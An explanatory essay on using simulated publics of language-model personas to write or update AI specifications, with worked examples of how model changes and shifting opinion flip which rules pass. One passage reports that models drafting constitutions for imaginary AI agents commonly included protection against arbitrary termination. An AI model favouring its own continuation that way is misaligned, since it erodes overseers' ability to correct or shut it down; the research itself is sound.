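An AI specification is a written statement of how an AI system should behave, which developers use to train or judge the system. Some researchers have proposed using simulated publics to write such rules or to decide how they apply. Unlike an out-of-date poll, which misleads its readers, an out-of-date rule affects every conversation the system has until someone changes it. Because a rule is either in the specification or not, a small error in measured support can reverse the decision to include it.

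### Proposals for simulating the public

An early and detailed plan is Jan Leike's *A proposal for importing society's values* (2023), which he posted on his blog while working at OpenAI. It builds on deliberative democracy, in which a small group of randomly chosen citizens, called a mini-public, studies a question, discusses it and reaches a decision. Leike would train a language model to imitate such groups in four steps:

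1. Collect questions that depend on values, such as how a chatbot should answer a request about a controversial subject.
2. Pay people from varied backgrounds to deliberate on these questions with help from an AI assistant, and record their discussions and decisions.
3. Train a model on the records, along with a page or two about each participant's life and convictions, so that it learns to deliberate as someone with that background.
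4. Give a new question to many copies of the model with different backgrounds, let them deliberate, and combine their views into one answer.

The main argument for simulation is that there are too many decisions for real mini-publics to make. Each one costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and can take months. Leike thinks a real mini-public could write a constitution for an AI system but could not judge every training example that applies it. He imagines a button in ChatGPT that lets users object to a reply and starts a simulated mini-public. If the simulated group disagreed with ChatGPT, people could review the case before it was used in training. He describes the simulation as a cheap approximation of human decisions and wants real people involved in important ones.

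Leike's plan deals with staleness more directly than with version instability. He would keep checking some results against real people and repeat the first three steps as moral views change. To test whether a decision is robust, he would vary the simulated participants and the method of combining their views. He does not propose varying the model, although Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 produced opposite majorities on abortion when they simulated the same people. If the provider retired the model, the developer would have to repeat the training on another one. The developer could still use the recorded human discussions, but they would show what people thought at the time.

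A small experiment on the forum LessWrong, *democratic ai constitution round robin debate and synthesis*, used no human participants. Its author asked a GPT model to list social groups and write a constitution for an AI system from the viewpoint of each of the five most common. The model picked millennials, women, conservatives, liberals and environmentalists. It then simulated debates between pairs of groups and merged their constitutions after each debate.

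The conservatives' draft mentioned limited government, free markets and personal responsibility, all of which disappeared in the merger with the liberals' draft. The rule of law disappeared in the next merger. The model stopped before it reached the environmentalists. The author meant the groups only as placeholders for individual voters, who would propose their own constitutions. The author also admitted that GPT did little more than pool ideas. A commenter objected that the method relies on whatever impression of different viewpoints the model has picked up from internet text.

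Google DeepMind researchers tested a much larger system in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026). AI agents interviewed simulated US adults about how to govern swarms of AI agents, then drafted a policy on the adults' behalf. In all 1,000 runs, the agents agreed so readily that the process ended at the earliest possible round. If simulated people accept almost any reasonable-sounding text, their approval is weak evidence that real people would accept it.

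Anthis and colleagues therefore switched to a task with unavoidable conflict, dividing a fixed budget among four AI safety priorities. In nearly 6,000 discussions, how closely the final budget matched a persona's wishes depended partly on which model ran the agent representing that persona. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those on Mistral Large the least. Agents also had more influence if they spoke later, wrote longer messages or cooperated less. A panel that mixes models could therefore give some personas' views more weight because of the model used to represent them. Running a separate panel on each model would avoid this.

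The researchers then tried the budget task with 746 real people. Most would rather join the discussion themselves than have an agent represent them, but they preferred an agent to giving their views to a single AI system that wrote the policy alone. Anthis and colleagues recommend the method for amplifying human input, not replacing it.

### Specifications that used real people

No AI developer is publicly known to have adopted rules from a simulated panel. Developers that have published details of public input asked real people.

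The best-documented example is *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), an experiment by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. The researchers asked 1,002 US adults to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. They then trained a model on the constitution that resulted from the 1,127 statements and 38,252 votes.

A rule needed more than a simple majority to pass. Huang and colleagues used voting patterns to divide participants into two opinion groups, then multiplied the shares of each group that agreed with a statement. A statement that 90% of one group and 80% of the other supported would score 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, narrowly missing the cut-off of 0.723. They chose that cut-off only to give the public constitution 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own, so that they could compare the two resulting models.

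This scoring method would magnify some errors if personas replaced the voters. Suppose 85% of each group supports a rule, which gives a score of 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.72. If a model understated support by 12 points in both groups, the score would fall to 0.73 × 0.73, or 0.53. If it overstated support by 12 points in one group and understated it by 12 in the other, the score would be 0.97 × 0.73, or 0.71, almost the same as the true score. Half of the statements in the experiment scored above 0.70, so the cut-off fell in a crowded part of the range, where small errors could change which rules passed.

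According to its *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI also asked more than 1,000 people worldwide how its models should behave and compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out the intended behaviour. The participants largely agreed with the Model Spec, and OpenAI made some changes where they did not. *Apertus* (2025) describes an open Swiss model whose developers surveyed people about the eleven principles of a Swiss AI Charter before using the charter in training.

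A change of model can affect how developers apply even a specification that people wrote or approved. The *Apertus* team had another language model, Qwen3-32B, score replies by how well they followed the charter, then used those scores in training. A different model might score the same replies differently under the same charter.

### Forty rules and one threshold

Suppose a developer tests 40 candidate rules on a simulated public. Support for the rules is spread evenly from 30% to 90%, and the developer adopts the 20 rules with at least 60%. The developer then switches to a new model, which moves support for each rule by 12 points, up or down at random, even though no real person has changed their mind.

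Only the 16 rules within 12 points of the threshold can change status. About half of them move towards it and cross it, so about eight of the 40 rules change status. In general,

rules that change status ≈ number of rules × average shift / range of support

or 40 × 12/60 = 8. The 12 points are an assumption, chosen to resemble the average error of Pew's digital twins. A minor update that moved support by only three points would change about two rules.

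The number of adopted rules can stay about the same even when the rules themselves change. On average, four rules enter the specification and four leave, so the new version still has about 20. If the new model instead raised support for every rule by 12 points, eight rules would also change status, but all of them would be additions.

The same formula works when real opinion moves and the model stays fixed. If the simulation was exactly right when the developer adopted the rules, and real support for each rule then moves by seven points in either direction, about five rules will have the wrong status. Rerunning the fixed model produces the original list, so the developer gets no warning, whereas after a change of model the developer can at least see that the list is different.

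Votes by real people also vary by chance. *Collective Constitutional AI* collected, on average, at most about 140 votes for each of the 275 statements that remained after moderators removed duplicates and unsuitable entries. The table applies that number of votes to the 40 rules and compares the result with the other cases:

| What changes | Rules affected, out of 40 |
|---|---|
| A new sample of 1,000 personas, same model | About 1 |
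| A new sample of 10,000 personas, same model | Fewer than 1 |
| A new sample of 140 real people per rule | About 3 |
| Real opinion moves by 7 points, model frozen | About 5 |
| A new model moves support by 12 points, opinion unchanged | About 8 |

Asking 1,000 real people about each rule instead of 140 would cut the number of changes due to chance from about three to about one. Adding personas reduces only the random variation in the first two rows.

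Simulation also saves little money on a list this short. Participants in *Collective Constitutional AI* voted on more than 30 statements each, on average, so 1,000 people could probably each vote on all 40 rules. At Pew's average payment of $11 per respondent, the vote would cost about $11,000 before recruitment and staff. Leike's argument about scale is much stronger for the individual cases a specification applies to, which can number in the millions.

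### What different models put in a constitution

In the example, someone has already written the candidate rules. If a language model writes them too, the choice of model can affect which subjects the rules cover.

In *Can AI agents make law?* (October 2026), Ricaud and Galushko had models from six families draft constitutions for an imaginary nation of AI agents. In each session, one model played all the characters, including an idealist, a pragmatist and a libertarian. The characters proposed articles, debated them and voted on a draft. The 40 sessions produced 627 clauses, which the researchers sorted into 11 themes.

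About six themes appeared in all or most sessions, including protection against arbitrary termination, but the emphasis otherwise differed by model family. Freedom of thought and expression made up 50% of the clauses from Z-AI's model, compared with 12% for OpenAI's GPT-OSS. Prohibitions and harm prevention made up 20% of the clauses for DeepSeek and Gemini each, and about 8% each for Mistral and Z-AI.

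The agents spoke as AIs writing rules for other AIs, not as simulated people, so these percentages do not show what a simulated public would want from a chatbot. The experiment used only one model from each family, in only four or eight sessions, and another model from the same family might have emphasized different things. But the experiment shows how a model can influence the result before any vote, because a rule that nobody proposes cannot pass. Only 33 clauses mentioned humans, and Gemini and Mistral wrote 27 of them. The instructions treated humans as visitors to the agents' world, which may have contributed.

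The procedure also affected the drafts. The software ran the characters in alphabetical order, so a digital rights expert's proposals always came first. That character supplied 36% of the clauses that the researchers could trace to a character, while most of the others supplied around 15%. Half of the sessions included an authoritarian character meant to oppose the rest. In two of the six families it voted for every provision, so giving characters opposing views does not guarantee that they will disagree.

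Ricaud and Galushko suggest combining models so that one can supply what another misses. Asking people for proposals would also help, since models trained on similar text may all miss the same subject.

### Whether a specification should follow opinion

A change in public opinion makes a specification out of date only if the specification is supposed to follow opinion. Leike argues that, without a process for including the public, technology companies will decide questions of value themselves and may choose whatever makes the most money. Huang and colleagues cite the philosopher Iason Gabriel, who argues that developers should look for principles that people widely consider fair rather than try to identify the one true moral theory. On this view, a rule loses some of its justification when the public stops accepting it.

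The opposing argument is that the public can be wrong. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* asks how the Ancient Greeks could have built a very powerful AI without dooming future generations. Many of them accepted slavery, and an AI that permanently enforced their values would have preserved it. An AI that followed public opinion could have changed when people did, but it would have defended slavery until then.

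Yudkowsky's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes a different goal, in which an extremely advanced AI would do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and understood themselves better, as far as most of them would then agree. He proposes this only for developers who are extremely confident that they can give an AI such a complicated goal. No poll can directly measure what people would want under those conditions, because nobody can interview people improved in these ways.

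Leike calls his plan a concrete step towards Yudkowsky's goal, but it represents the values people hold now. The developer would wait for real people to change their minds and then record new discussions. Leike accepts that this limits moral progress to human speed. Waiting also gives the developer a way to check the model, since a simulated public whose values moved ahead of real people's would count as wrong. Under Yudkowsky's goal, the same result could be an error or an improvement, and the developer could not tell which from a survey.

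How often a specification needs updating also depends on how quickly the opinions behind its rules change. Rules that rest on stable values, probably including a rule against deceiving users, may need checking only every few years.

Attitudes to wars and presidents can change within months, but a specification rarely needs to change with them. A developer can tell a chatbot to describe the main arguments about a military strike fairly, and that rule still works if approval of the strike falls by ten points. Rewriting the rule after every poll would make the chatbot less predictable with little benefit.

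New questions about AI are harder, because specifications have to deal with them while many people are still forming a view. Repeated surveys show how quickly attitudes can move. The table combines results from Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), a Quinnipiac poll described by Birnbaum (2026), in *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*, and a poll by Gallup and Bentley University described in Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*:

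| View among US adults | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew) | 37% in 2021 | 52% in June 2026 |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs (Pew) | 64% in 2024 | 71% in June 2026 |
| AI will do more harm than good in their daily lives (Quinnipiac) | 44% in April 2025 | 55% in March 2026 |
| AI is likely to reduce job opportunities (Quinnipiac) | 56% in April 2025 | 70% in March 2026 |
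| AI does more harm than good (Gallup and Bentley) | 31% | Nearly 40% a year later |

The changes were uneven. According to Pew Research Center, most of the rise in concern among people aged 30 and over came in the first two years, while concern among younger adults kept growing. The increase in the Gallup and Bentley poll followed two years of improving attitudes, so a developer who had assumed that improvement would continue would have got even the direction of change wrong.

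These questions measure feelings and expectations about AI, not support for particular rules. Someone can become more worried about jobs without changing how they want a chatbot to behave. But if support for rules moved as fast as the Quinnipiac answer on harm, which moved 11 points in 11 months, about seven of the 40 rules in the example would have the wrong status within a year.

People who want specifications to follow opinion can argue that early answers reflect little experience of AI, so later ones deserve more weight. *Collective Constitutional AI* excluded people who were unfamiliar with generative AI, and many of them have presumably encountered it since. People who want more stable rules can reply that opinion that changes quickly may change back, and that a rule adopted during a period of alarm could soon look like a mistake. Discussion may help distinguish considered views from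 first reactions. Anthis and colleagues found that participants changed their policy views after taking part, and changed them more when they joined the discussion themselves than when an agent represented them.

### What each approach would require

Freezing the model, updating it and asking people would each require different things of a developer that wanted to use a simulated panel. The requirements below are inferences from the evidence on simulated publics, except where a source is named.

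A developer that freezes the model should present the specification as a dated record of what one model produced. Besides the model's version, prompts, settings and raw answers, the record should include its training cutoff, the personas and their weights, the order in which they spoke, and the adopted and rejected rules. If a language model later judges whether replies follow the specification, the record should also include that model's version.

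Ricaud and Galushko documented their work well. They give the model identifiers and session dates, and they published every prompt, transcript and vote. But one of the models, Elephant Alpha, came from an undisclosed developer, which makes its training cutoff hard to establish. An open-weight model with known origins would be a safer choice for a specification that users may want to challenge years later.

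Because the model stays frozen, each rule also needs an expiry date. The developer can estimate one from how far support exceeds the threshold and how fast opinion on the subject has been changing:

time until the next check = (support − threshold − margin of error) / speed of change

Suppose 71% of people support a rule, the threshold is 60% and the survey's margin of error is three points. Support can fall eight points before it is within the margin of error of the threshold. If opinion moves by 3.5 points a year, as it did on Pew's question about jobs, the rule needs checking after a little over two years. At 12 points a year, the rate implied by Quinnipiac's question about harm, it needs checking after eight months. A rule with 62% support is already within the margin of error of the threshold, so the developer should ask more people before adopting it.

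The support figure has to come from people, because a simulation's error may be larger than the eight points that remain. An expired rule should normally stay in force until the developer has checked it. Otherwise, users could lose a protection just because nobody had run a survey.

*Collective Constitutional AI* set no expiry date for its constitution. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) used the constitution's 75 clauses to judge newly trained models more than two years after the public vote in 2023. A fixed set of rules is useful for comparing training methods, but a high score shows agreement with the 2023 public, whose views may have changed.

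A developer that prefers to update the model should retest every rule on the list with each new version, because those that failed before may now pass. Neumann and colleagues suggest cheap checks to run before paying for human answers. The model's average opinion should lie between the opinions it gives for different groups, its answers should stay fairly stable across minor updates, and the differences between groups should match what experts expect. None of the models they tested passed every check.

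The developer should also adopt a rule only if it passes under several models, each with its own panel. Suppose each of three models is equally likely to overstate or understate real support by 12 points, independently of the others. A rule with 55% real support then has a one in two chance of reaching the 60% needed to pass in any one model, but only a one in eight chance of reaching it in all three. A rule with 65% real support has the same one in eight chance, so the test also rejects popular rules. It therefore makes most sense when adopting an unpopular rule would do more harm than leaving out a popular one. If the models share their errors, using three adds little protection.

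Human answers are most useful near the threshold. If the simulated results were off by at most 12 points, the developer could accept the 12 rules above 72%, reject the 12 below 48% and ask people about the 16 in between. Some of the errors in Pew's test were far larger than 12 points, so the developer should also ask people about a random selection of the other 24. Correcting the simulated results with those answers would give a human benchmark with a known date for the next model. Once a rule is in force, the developer should change it only if human answers show that support has changed, because otherwise the list would change with every model.

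Frequent changes can be a problem even when they come from people. The LessWrong experimenter noted that if enough users revised their proposals, a merged constitution would change too quickly unless the revisions were batched. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, the company has a process for modifying individual elements of its specification. A developer with such a process could renew each rule on a separate date instead of replacing the whole document.

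A developer that relies on people would use the simulated panel only to suggest rules and anticipate objections, then put every rule to a vote of real people. This would partly answer objections based on consent. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024), for example, argues that language models should stay out of formal democratic decisions. The vote would provide the dated human benchmark, but the rules would still need expiry dates because voters can change their minds. For the many individual cases that people have no time to judge, the developer could follow Leike's plan by having simulated mini-publics judge them and regularly giving a random selection of the same cases to real mini-publics.
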